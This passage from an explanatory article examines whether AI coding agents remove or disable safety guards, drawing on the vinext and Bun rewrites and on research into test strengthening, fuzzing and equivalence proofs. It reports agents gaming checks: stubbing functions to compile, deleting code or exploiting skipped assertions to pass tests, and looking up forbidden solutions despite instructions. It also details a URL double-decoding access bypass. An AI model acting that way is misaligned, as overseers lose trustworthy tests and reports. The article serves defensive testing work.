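Even a small $d$ matters when agents make many changes. In a hypothetical project where one change in a thousand disables a guard and the tests miss two-thirds of those, 3,000 changes would disable about two guards without a test failing.

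The evidence for a small $d$ is also indirect. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied deletions that developers had made, where keeping the code was usually the mistake. They also counted the models' deletions beyond the developers' own, but not how many of those removed a guard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that agents often break existing behaviour while carrying out a request, so reluctance to delete code does not mean that old code keeps working.

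A guard can stop working while every line of it stays in the program, as the SymPy patch shows. Suppose an agent must make the pump deliver 80 units to a measuring cup during calibration. It might write:

`dose = requested if calibrating else min(requested, 50)`

If the pump can enter calibration mode while connected to a patient, the patient has lost the cap's protection, even though the cap is still there and the change may be exactly what the engineers wanted.

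This kind of change is harder for tests to detect than a deletion. A test that requests 80 units and checks the dose detects a deleted cap, but it misses the calibration exception unless it also runs in calibration mode. Suppose 1% of random tests request more than 50 units, and 1% independently use calibration mode. Only one test in 10,000 would then detect the exception, compared with one in 100 for the deleted cap. An agent that adds exceptions instead of deleting guards may therefore both lower $d$ and raise $m$. A deletion experiment would not reveal this problem, because it measures only whether tests detect the removal of a whole guard.

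Keeping old code can also weaken a new guard. In the most common form of Guard-and-Go, the added condition handles the case in the bug report, and the old code still handles every other input. If the old code is unsafe, the fix protects against only the reported attack. Mierczuk and colleagues found failures of this kind in the vulnerability patches that covered only some of the dangerous paths.

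Agents may also start to delete more code. Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples to a small model's training, and its tendency to keep unwanted code fell by 13.9 percentage points. It also did better on SWE-bench Verified, which gives developers a reason to train larger models the same way. But even when the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to remove, it failed 19.5% of the tasks, now mostly because it deleted code beyond those lines or added new code. If any of the extra code it deletes is a guard that no test triggers, the tests will still pass.

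## What happened in real projects that relied on passing tests?

Benchmark researchers choose tasks for which they have security tests. Real projects often lack such tests, so people may find a missing guard only if they look for it. People looked for missing guards in two large programs that AI systems wrote in 2026. Both were rewrites of existing software, so the old versions showed which protections the new ones should have had.

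### vinext, a replacement for Next.js

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, made by Vercel. In February 2026, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI models to write a replacement called vinext. The work took about a week and cost around $1,100 in model fees.

In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes his workflow. He defined a task, the model wrote the code and some tests, and he ran the test suite. He merged the change if the tests passed; otherwise, the model received the error messages and tried again. Other AI agents reviewed the changes, and Faulkner stepped in when the model went wrong.

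The suite grew to more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 end-to-end tests, which run a whole website in a browser. Faulkner copied some of the tests from Next.js, and the model wrote others. He warned that vinext was experimental, but a US government team was already using it for a beta version of one of its sites.

Security reports soon followed. Vercel's chief executive, posting on X as rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes a scan by the security company's AI tool, which produced 45 findings. An employee discarded the minor ones and the false alarms, then confirmed the remaining 24 by hand. The tool rated 4 of these critical and 7 high, but Hacktron cautions that the tool often misjudges severity and that many of the findings share a cause.

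Vercel and Hacktron both had something to gain, since vinext competes with Vercel's product and Hacktron sells scans like this one. But Hacktron published requests that reproduce several of the flaws, and reports that Cloudflare fixed them. The evidence that the flaws existed is therefore stronger than the evidence for their number or severity.

### How a request got past the access check

Websites built with Next.js often put their access checks in middleware, code that runs before the page is served. For example, if someone who isn't logged in requests an address beginning with `/admin`, the middleware might send them to the login page.

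Web addresses can contain encoded characters. `%61` stands for the letter `a`, and `%25` stands for the percent sign itself. Hacktron found that an attacker could reach the admin page without logging in by requesting `/%2561dmin`:

1. vinext decoded the address once, which turned `%25` into a percent sign and gave `/%61dmin`.
2. The middleware checked whether this began with `/admin`. It did not, so the middleware let the request through.
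3. vinext decoded the address again, got `/admin`, and served the page.

Next.js decodes the address once and uses the result at every stage. In vinext, each stage worked correctly by itself, but the stages interpreted the address differently.

For an ordinary address such as `/admin`, decoding twice gives the same result as decoding once. A test can therefore detect the flaw only if it requests a protected page without logging in and uses an address that still contains an encoded character after the first decoding. Functional tests rarely do either, so a suite can have thousands of them and none that does both.

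One of the other flaws could make vinext mix up the login details of two users when it handled their requests at the same time. According to Hacktron, the tests missed this because they sent one request at a time.

### Would more of the original tests have helped?

A second access-check bypass came from how Cloudflare chose which tests to copy. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, reports that websites could put their access checks in a function named `proxy`, as recent versions of Next.js allow. This worked during development, but in the finished site vinext looked only for functions with two other names, so it ran no check.

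Sanglé-Ferrière works for cubic, which also sells code scanning. He says Cloudflare first decided which features vinext supported and then copied tests for those features. Next.js has tests for what happens when a middleware file lacks the function it needs, but Cloudflare did not copy them because it considered middleware already covered. Those tests might not have exposed the naming mistake. But if they had led Cloudflare to make vinext stop with an error whenever it found no function it recognized, the mistake would have visibly broken the site instead of leaving it unprotected.

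Even copying every Next.js test would not have revealed one flaw in vinext. It could store one user's private data and serve it to the next user, because it ignored the part of a request that identifies the user. Next.js avoids this by not sharing stored replies when a request contains login details. Hacktron says this rule developed in response to past incidents and was in neither the documentation nor the tests.

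None of this shows an AI system deleting a guard from working code. vinext was new, so most of its flaws were missing or inadequate guards. But a website that moved to it from Next.js could lose protection without any change to its own code. For instance, vinext by default did not run middleware on addresses beginning with `/api`, where sites often serve private data, so an access check in a site's middleware would not run on those requests.

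The case also doesn't show that a human team would have done better. Hacktron says first versions written by people are just as fragile.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. In May 2026, they moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

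*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He therefore has an interest in the port's success, but he also lists what went wrong.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once, and after 11 days Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He estimates the port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

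Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new programs. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the suite passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The developers did adjust some tests. One gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because a file that is nested too deeply can crash the program. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test, even though the guard against deep nesting had not been removed.

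### Checks beyond the test suite

Sumner took other precautions besides testing. Before the port began, Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. For each translated file, two other copies of Claude compared the Rust with the Zig original to find differences in behaviour. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching mistakes and read much of the code himself.

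At one stage, Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile. Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do what the original functions did. Repair tools took the same shortcut when they deleted code to make a test pass. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

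After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. They also began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means feeding them automatically generated inputs. By July, the fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### Did the port lose any safety checks?

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and describes four:

| In the Zig version | In the Rust version | Effect |
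|---|---|---|
| An assertion also updated a list of files | Release builds skipped the whole assertion, including the update | Live reloading sometimes broke |
| Bun ignored a stray byte at the end of some text | Bun crashed | Some files became unreadable |
| Bun could store about 8.4 million long filenames | Bun could store 270,272 | Large projects reached the limit and crashed |
| Bun replaced colour codes only in its own part of a message | Bun also altered text inserted into the message | A stray letter appeared |

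None of these four removed a guard, and the third revealed one that the port had added. On macOS and Linux, Bun's developers had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks, which stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The Rust version included those checks, so it crashed where the Zig version could have overwritten other data.

The first regression shows how a guard could disappear. If an assertion had contained a call that enforced a limit, release builds would have skipped that call too. Tests on debug builds, which keep the assertions, would still have passed.

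Sumner does not describe the other 15 regressions, so a lost guard could be among them. Other evidence suggests that the port did lose some guards, at least for a time. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis written with the help of AI agents, includes copies of internal audits that Bun's developers deleted from the project just before the merge.

One of those audits examined guards that were present in the Rust source but missing from the compiled program. A Rust function can declare that nothing else will change an object while the function is using it. The compiler may then remove a repeated check on the object, since the result should be the same. But some of Bun's functions made this declaration and then called other code that could change the object. One of them checked whether a task was finished, ran code that could finish it, and then checked again, but the compiler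 removed the second check.

The auditors started with 277 suspicious places in the code and read the compiled instructions for the most likely ones. They found 23 places where the program used an outdated value. Some of these errors removed a guard, while others corrupted a counter or caused an endless loop. Another 46 places broke the same rule but happened to compile safely.

MITRE's catalogue entry on compilers that remove security-critical code describes this kind of loss. Comparing the Zig and Rust source might not reveal it, because the guard appears in both.

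When michaellady looked at the merged source, 22 of the 23 places seemed to have been fixed. The remaining one handles data arriving over encrypted connections, and the compiler had removed its checks for whether the connection had been closed. If the compiler still removed them in the merged version, Bun's entire test suite passed without them. This is uncertain because michaellady checked the source, not the newly compiled program.

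### The reported undefined behaviour

Two days after the merge, a separate complaint about memory safety was drawing attention online. Undefined behaviour is any program behaviour that the language's rules don't cover, such as reading memory the program has already released. Rust is designed to prevent this except in code marked `unsafe`, where programmers must make sure themselves that some of the rules are followed.

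The complaint was that ordinary Rust code could trigger undefined behaviour in Bun. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* summarizes the demonstration, which created a file path from some text, released the text's memory, and then requested the path, getting back a reference to the released memory. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) adds that a proposed fix marked the function as `unsafe` to warn programmers that they must keep the text in memory.

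The demonstration proved that the function was unsafe to call in this way, but not that Bun ever did so. The port had failed to gain a compile-time check that Rust normally provides. The demonstration does not show that the port deleted a guard, since Zig does not make this check.

The person who reported the problem used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for undefined behaviour. Miri has the same basic limit as a test suite. According to the Rust project's documentation, it can detect only what happens in a particular run, so finding no problem does not prove that the code is safe.

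Other functions were also presented as safe when they were not, according to an AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published a week after the merge. The audit made fixing them the first priority. It also counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks in the Rust code and estimated that about 9,300 could be replaced with safe code.

Bun's developers also found more conventional security problems. According to michaellady, within two days of the merge they had added fixes for problems from a list of 36 that an attacker could reach. They discarded three automatically generated fixes because two introduced new memory errors and the third added a check that did not block the attack.

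Some of these problems may also have been in the Zig version, but no published account of the port describes running the same attacks on both versions.

### Evidence that the port went well

In other respects, the port seems to have succeeded. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are not in the Rust one. In one test, he had each version package the same project 2,000 times in a row. The Zig version's memory use grew to 6,745 MB, while the Rust version's levelled off at about 609 MB.

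Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, found something similar. A script that repeatedly used online file storage was using more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds on the old version, but stayed below about 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma also reports that its database connections no longer got stuck when a paused program resumed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent developer, notes that the first stable release followed on 20 August. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), report further savings in memory and processing time. Those savings also reflect other work, such as a change in how Bun allocates memory, so they don't isolate the effect of the port.

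This is good evidence that Bun still does what its users ask, but weaker evidence about its guards, because everyday use, like a functional test, consists mostly of safe inputs. The security reviews and fuzzing are more relevant because they looked for unsafe inputs.

Bun's port had several advantages over vinext. Its developers knew the old program well, ran their own complete test suite, and spent about 150 times as much on the models. The reviewers also had a Zig original for every file, so they could notice a missing guard even if no test covered it. Faulkner's models worked mainly from Next.js's documentation and a selection of its tests. These differences probably helped, but two projects are too few to show which mattered most. Outside security companies also didn't publish comparable scans of both.

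### A catalogue of failures in 15 applications

Most people use coding agents on smaller projects than these. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, tested five AI coding tools in November 2025 by building more than 15 applications with them. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, which it published in January 2026.

One of its main findings was that agents often hide errors. In a journal application, when a user's request for an AI-written summary failed, the agent's code logged the error for developers, but the user kept seeing "Generating…". The program did not crash, so a test that checked only for crashes would have passed.

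Hiding errors can also disable a guard without deleting it. Suppose the infusion pump's guard raises an error when a request exceeds 50 units. An agent might write code that catches the error, logs it and delivers the requested dose anyway. The guard still detects the overdose but no longer prevents it. A test that calls the guard directly would still pass. To catch the problem, a test would have to request, say, 80 units from the whole pump and check the dose delivered.

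DAPLab also says that agents often ignore safety checks when they look for the easiest way to meet a request. In its example, an agent failed to distinguish administrators from ordinary users, and so revealed information from private code. The agent had never added that check. The lab built its applications from scratch, and its catalogue includes no cases of agents removing existing checks. The lab gives no failure rates because it aimed to identify patterns.

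### Refactoring by coding agents

Agents are more likely to disturb an existing guard when they refactor, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Losing a guard during refactoring is therefore always a mistake. Researchers can study agents' refactoring through pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging.

In one study of agents' pull requests, 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits (recorded sets of edits) whose descriptions did not mention them. Someone relying on the description might not think to check whether a guard had survived. In another study, developers merged 322 of 438 refactoring requests (74%) for Python projects, and some of the changes introduced new security warnings.

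A security warning does not necessarily mean that a guard was lost, and a scanner can miss a lost guard. For example, deleting the pump's cap would leave the line `dose = requested`, which a general-purpose scanner is unlikely to flag. A merge does not establish that a change was safe either, since the reviewers may have relied on the same tests as the agent.

### Why these records can't give a rate of guard removal

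To estimate $d$, the share of agents' changes that remove or disable a working guard, researchers would need a representative sample of changes and a reliable way to identify those that do this. None of the evidence from real projects provides both.

vinext and Bun are not a representative sample. They attracted scrutiny because they were large, fast and widely publicized, and some of the companies that examined vinext profit from finding flaws. The number of flaws also depends on how hard people look. Hacktron's 24 confirmed findings can't be divided by vinext's 1,700 tests, or by its number of changes, to give a meaningful rate.

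Pull requests offer a broader sample, but their merge status doesn't indicate whether a change removed a guard. If nobody notices the removal, the pull request looks like any other successful change. Researchers could search for later fixes that restored a guard, but they would find only the removals that someone had noticed.

A small rate would also be hard to measure even with perfect detection. If one change in a thousand removed a guard, the chance that 438 randomly chosen pull requests would include no such change is

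$$0.999^{438} \approx 0.65.$$

Researchers would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a much larger sample to estimate the rate with any precision. For each change that affected a guard, they would have to find an input the guard was meant to block and run the program on it before and after the change.

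## Can a better test suite catch the removal?

The deletion experiments that measure a test suite can also improve it, because each deletion that the tests don't catch reveals a missing test. A team can run such an experiment on its own project before it lets a tool change the code.

### Deleting each guard in turn

The steps below generalize what Hill did with his verifier:

1. Run every test on the unmodified program, and stop if any fail. Otherwise, every deletion will look detected.
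2. List the guards. Hill's script searched for the statement that records a refusal. In other programs, the list might include `throw` statements, permission checks and limits.
3. Delete one guard, run the tests, restore the guard and repeat with the next.
4. For each surviving deletion, find an input that this guard blocks, and write a test that supplies it and asserts the exact result.
5. Delete the guard again and confirm that the new test fails because the program accepts the input.

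The last step matters because another guard may block the same input. Hill had to rewrite several tests for this reason. He had altered a file to trigger one refusal, but the altered file no longer matched its digital fingerprint, so the verifier refused it even without the guard he meant to test.

The procedure can be quick. Hill tested 143 deletions in less than six minutes on one computer. He now runs it automatically and requires the tests to detect at least 99% of the deletions. When the threshold was 94%, the check once failed because he had added a comparison without testing it.

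A percentage score can mislead if the list of guards changes. Hill showed that moving four refusal statements into one shared function shortened his list from 146 guards to 143. Deleting the shared statement disables all four refusals at once, so a test for any one of them detects the deletion. The score rises even though the tests may no longer detect the loss of just one refusal. Hill's script now stops if the number of guards differs from what he expects.

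### A test at 51 units

In the infusion pump example, the procedure would delete the cap from `dose = min(requested, 50)`, and the tests at 5, 10 and 20 units would still pass. The missing test requests 51 units and asserts a dose of 50. It fails without the cap because the dose is then 51.

A request for 80 units would also reveal the deletion, but a value just above the limit detects more mistakes. The table shows the dose that different versions of the code would deliver:

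| Version of the code | Request 50 | Request 51 | Request 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cap | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cap deleted | 50 | 51 | 80 |
| Cap applied only to requests above 60 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Cap lowered to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cap skipped in calibration mode | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The test at 51 detects a cap that starts too late, which the test at 80 misses. None of the three detects the calibration exception, and the procedure doesn't call for a test that would.

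### What the procedure misses

Hill's search for guards missed six places where his verifier rejects input in some other way, such as by returning early. It also can't find guards that nobody wrote. After his tests detected every deletion he scored, an outside auditor showed that the verifier still accepted a bundle in which one file had been replaced with a link to a file elsewhere on the computer.

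**Rules that several parts enforce together.** When two guards enforce the same limit, as in the pump's software and its motor driver, each can hide the other's deletion from the tests. Someone might conclude that each guard is redundant and remove both. Testing deletions in pairs would reveal the problem, but 143 guards form 10,153 pairs, which would take about seven hours at Hill's speed. Other rules have no guard of their own to delete. In vinext, the access check failed because two stages decoded an address differently, and no single line was responsible for keeping them consistent.

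A subtler fault can leave a guard in place but make it check the wrong variable, as in one of the changes that Garg and colleagues generated. A test that detects the guard's deletion may also detect this fault, but only if the test's input makes the two variables differ in a way that changes the guard's result.

### Tests that generate their own inputs

Hand-picked examples cover only the cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, a developer instead states a rule that should hold for a whole range of inputs, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the pump, two rules would be

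$$\text{dose}(r) \leq 50 \quad \text{for every request } r,$$

$$\text{dose}(r) = r \quad \text{whenever } 0 \leq r \leq 50.$$

The second rule is there because a pump that never delivered anything would satisfy the first.

The generator still has to produce an unsafe input, and random sampling may miss such inputs if they are rare. If it produces only typical requests of 1 to 50 units, the test will never detect the deleted cap.

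Fuzzing needs even less from the developer, because a fuzzer usually checks only for crashes and hangs. Black-box fuzzers generate inputs without using information about the program's internals, while coverage-guided fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and modify them to create new ones.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used both kinds on ten Linux utilities that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the documentation. These versions were typically at least as reliable as the standard human-written ones, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. This is good evidence about crashes, but a fuzzer with the same oracle would not detect the removal of the pump's cap, because an overdose doesn't crash the software.

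Differential fuzzing runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and compares their outputs. The old version serves as the oracle, so nobody has to write down the rule.

| Method | Test oracle | Detects the deleted cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test | The right dose for one request | If the request exceeds 50 |
| Property-based test | A rule for all requests | If the tool generates a request above 50 |
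| Ordinary fuzzing | No crash or hang | No |
| Differential fuzzing | The old version's output | If the tool generates a request above 50 |

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much differential fuzzing adds to ordinary tests. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up small Python programs without changing what they did, then ran each original and its new version on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 3,538 usable new versions, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input, and the existing tests had missed 202 of those.

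Having more tests did not help much. One of the three sets of programs averaged 21 tests per program and another had only 3, but the tests for each set missed about 22% of the changed programs. A likely reason is that many of the extra tests follow similar paths through the code. The programs were short exercises and the models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current agents working on large projects.

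The set-up can also miss the removal of a guard against invalid input. Dristi and Dwyer restricted the fuzzer to inputs that satisfied each program's expected types and conditions. This avoids meaningless differences, but it may leave no inputs that trigger the guard. To detect lost guards, a differential fuzzer must include inputs that the old program rejects.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and developers had merged into real projects. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Some of these changes may be harmless, and the count does not separate out those involving guards.

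Differential fuzzing has usually taken a lot of manual work to set up. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a public tool that automates much of that work and needs no existing tests. Brown and colleagues earlier built a similar tool, DIFFER, to find the faults in their debloated programs.

### Adding tests that reject plausible wrong patches

A language model can write more realistic bad patches than those made by deleting a guard. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

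In the first stage, the model read each issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and then wrote more tests. A separate program identified the lines in the same function or class that affected the changed code or depended on it. The model then wrote tests to execute any of these lines that no test had covered.

In the second stage, the model wrote incorrect patches that looked reasonable and passed the original tests. If one also passed the new tests, the model added a test that the patch would fail.

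One issue required Django, a web framework, to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 failed the new test, which used a password that was not text.

Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

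Most of the improvement came from adding tests against plausible wrong patches. The model's initial tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and adding the tests against wrong patches raised it to 251. The likely reason is that many of the original tests already ran the relevant code but did not check what it did.

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches that differ from the developers' own, so Yu and colleagues took several precautions:

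- The model looked for tests that relied on incidental details of the developers' fix and made them more general.
- Some of the patches from the second stage turned out to be correct alternatives, as judged by a majority vote of three models. If a test rejected one of these, the model loosened the test.
- The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand.

The hand inspection was necessary because overly strict tests remained in 53 tasks after the automatic checks. For example, one test limited a message to 42 characters only because the developers had happened to choose that limit. The researchers corrected these tests. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total, would have been rejected.

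Both figures are higher than the 11% that an earlier audit of three agents estimated for incorrect patches. The agents differ, and some overly strict tests may remain, so the 20% is best read as approximate. It also covers errors of every kind. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by hand and found that most contained faulty logic or an incomplete fix, but they did not count lost guards.

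The method needs a correct patch to start from, which a project doesn't have when an agent submits a new change. It also analyzes only the function or class that the patch changes, so it can miss a guard elsewhere that depends on that code.

### Security tests from known vulnerabilities

Public records of fixed vulnerabilities provide both an unsafe and a safe version of a program. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to generate security tests automatically. SusVibes, built by some of the same researchers, relied on tests that developers had written.

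For each vulnerability, an AI agent first states what must never happen, such as an attacker's script running in another user's browser. It then lists ways to attempt the attack through several entry points, input encodings and code paths. Finally, it writes tests that carry out these attacks and assert that the harmful effect does not occur.

The tests check whether an attack succeeds, because a program can often prevent it in several ways. For example, a program might stop an unauthorized visitor by showing an error or by sending them to the login page. A test that required the error would wrongly reject a program that sends them to the login page.

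Wang and colleagues then run each set of tests on both versions of the program in fresh environments. They accept the set only if at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Both runs must also finish without test errors, so that a missing package or a failed connection does not look like a detected attack.

The generated tests were compared with developers' own security tests on 2,450 agent-written solutions to 347 tasks. All the solutions had passed the functional tests.

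| | Developers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The two kinds of test agreed on 93% of the solutions, and the researchers treated those results as correct. They settled the rest by attacking the solutions and checking the results by hand. A vulnerable solution that passed both kinds of test therefore counted as secure, so the rejection rates of over 98% are probably too high. The comparison of false alarms is more convincing, because the researchers checked the cases where the tests disagreed.

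The developers' tests and the generated tests also missed vulnerabilities for different reasons. When the developers' tests missed one, it was usually because a test covered only one input or path. The generated tests more often missed one because they replaced part of the program with a stand-in and so never observed the unsafe behaviour.

AuraForge can produce tests only for vulnerabilities already found and fixed. Many guards have worked since they were written, so they have no such vulnerability on record. But a team could validate tests for these guards in the same way, by treating the current program as the safe version and a copy without the guard as the vulnerable one.

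### Do the checks themselves work?

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't judge the code by reading it, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents. When she found a problem, she had an agent fix it and look for similar ones. She also deliberately recreated specific failures to confirm that the corresponding tests failed.

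Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside references she had not consulted when building them, including two lists of common web security risks and the relevant US health-privacy rules. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 recognized security items (82%). Each covered item had a check, but that check would not necessarily detect every failure of that kind.

Some of the checks gave false reassurance. One audit had stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks did not lower the score. If 10 out of 100 checks failed to run and the other 90 passed, the report would show 100%. Several backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data.

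Hill made a similar mistake. One of his scripts reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles when the verifier had never started, because the script counted any error as a refusal. Running a valid bundle first would have revealed the problem, since the script would have reported that bundle as refused too. A similar problem occurs when a test's assertions silently stop running, which repair tools have exploited.

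A monitor that can act on its own can also cause harm. In the most serious incident Ferris and Bonilla describe, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The study covers one operator and one platform, and it describes individual incidents without measuring how often the checks caught recreated failures. Still, it suggests that a project should record the expected number of checks and treat a missing result as a failure.

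### Keeping tests out of the agent's reach

A coding agent can often edit the tests as well as the code. If it removes the pump's cap and the test at 51 units fails, it could delete that test or change the expected dose to 51.

It is unclear how often agents weaken tests in this way. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests that involved agents with 3,122 that showed no sign of them. The pull requests involving agents more often added tests, while the others more often changed or deleted existing ones. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether the tests that agents changed would have caught the removal of a guard.

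New tests from an agent may add little protection. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Only about half of those that changed code also changed tests. Among the requests that changed both, the agent's tests increased coverage in 36% of the Java requests and 23% of the Python ones. These figures may understate the benefit, because a test can be useful without increasing coverage, for instance by adding an assertion.

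Wu and colleagues warned that an agent can also base its tests on the same misreading as its code. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that language models write less accurate tests, and find fewer bugs, when the prompt contains incorrect code.

One precaution is to write the tests first. Shafique and colleagues had an agent derive tests from each utility's documentation before any agent wrote the code. An agent working this way can't copy mistakes from the code into the tests, but if it misreads the documentation, it may still make the same error in both. Using a different model to write the tests might make this less likely.

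A stronger precaution is to keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. Wang and colleagues add their security tests in a separate environment, only after the agent has finished, and discard any edits the agent made to files the tests use.

Telling an agent not to cheat does not always work. In 5,174 runs on SusVibes, the instructions forbade agents from looking up the original solution, but the project's history and the internet were still available. The agents found and used the solution in 16% of the runs, mostly by searching the project's history. Wang and colleagues responded by removing the history and blocking internet access. The agents in these runs were trying to find an answer rather than disable a test.

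Hidden tests have drawbacks. An agent can't learn from failures it isn't shown, and if it may resubmit until it passes, it can gradually infer from the results what the tests check. Someone also has to update the tests when the program legitimately changes, as Bun's developers did with their test of deep nesting.

A project can limit these drawbacks by letting the agent see and edit ordinary tests while protecting the tests for guards. It would run the protected tests on each finished change and require a person to approve any edit to them.

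Another check is to run the agent's new tests on the old program. If the agent was only supposed to reorganize the code, those tests should pass on both versions. A test that expects 80 units for a request of 80 would fail on the old pump program, which delivers only 50, revealing that the agent changed the limit.

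## What does proving that old and new code behave alike add?

Differential fuzzing can reveal a lost guard without a written rule, but it compares the old and new versions only on the inputs it tries. A proof can cover every input, including the rare unsafe ones that a guard exists to block.

Proofs that old and new code behave alike suit changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as refactoring, optimisation and translation into another programming language. A bug fix or a new feature changes behaviour on purpose, so it needs a different kind of check.

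### Equivalence and refinement

Two versions of a program are equivalent if they give the same result on every input:

$$\forall x \in X:\ P(x) = P'(x).$$

Suppose the old program $P$ satisfies a safety property $\varphi$, so that $\varphi(x, P(x))$ is true for every input $x$. If the new program $P'$ is equivalent to $P$, then $\varphi(x, P'(x))$ is also true for every $x$, and nobody has to know what $\varphi$ is to prove the equivalence. But equivalence also preserves faults, so if the infusion pump's software never had a cap, an equivalent version won't have one either.

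Equivalence can be too strict, because programming languages sometimes allow more than one behaviour. For example, C doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call, so a compiler may choose. Write $B_P(x)$ for the set of behaviours that $P$ allows on input $x$. The new program refines the old one if it does only what the old one allowed:

$$\forall x \in X:\ B_{P'}(x) \subseteq B_P(x).$$

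If the old program allows exactly one behaviour on each input, refinement is the same as equivalence. If the old program's behaviour on some input is undefined, the language allows any behaviour, so any new program is acceptable on that input.

### How a solver finds a counterexample

Many tools compare programs with an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The tool translates both versions into formulas and asks for an input on which their results differ. For the pump with the deleted cap, with $r$ for the request, $d$ for the old dose and $d'$ for the new one, the conditions are

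$$d = \min(r, 50), \qquad d' = r, \qquad d \neq d'.$$

If $r$ is 50 or less, both doses equal $r$, which contradicts the last condition. If $r$ is more than 50, the old dose is 50 and the new one is larger, so any request above 50 is a counterexample. For example, the solver might return 51, where the old program delivers 50 units and the new one delivers 51.

Suppose a programmer had kept the cap but rewritten it as `50 if requested > 50 else requested`. No request satisfies all three conditions, and when the solver establishes this, it has proved the versions equivalent. The proof covers all the roughly four billion values that a 32-bit request can take. A common method represents each number as 32 true-or-false values and rules out large groups of combinations together, rather than trying each number separately.

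A solver can also find the calibration exception, `requested if calibrating else min(requested, 50)`. It treats `calibrating` as another unknown and returns a request of 51 with calibration on, a combination that random tests would rarely include.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) points out that no algorithm can decide equivalence correctly for all programs. A tool may therefore prove that the old and new code are equivalent, find a counterexample, or give up, often because it runs out of time. Developers who want a guarantee of equivalence have to treat an inconclusive comparison as a failure.

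### Checking each result of a compiler

A compiler rewrites a program many times to make it faster, and each rewrite is supposed to preserve behaviour. Proving that a compiler always does this requires reasoning about the whole compiler. Translation validation instead checks the result of each run.

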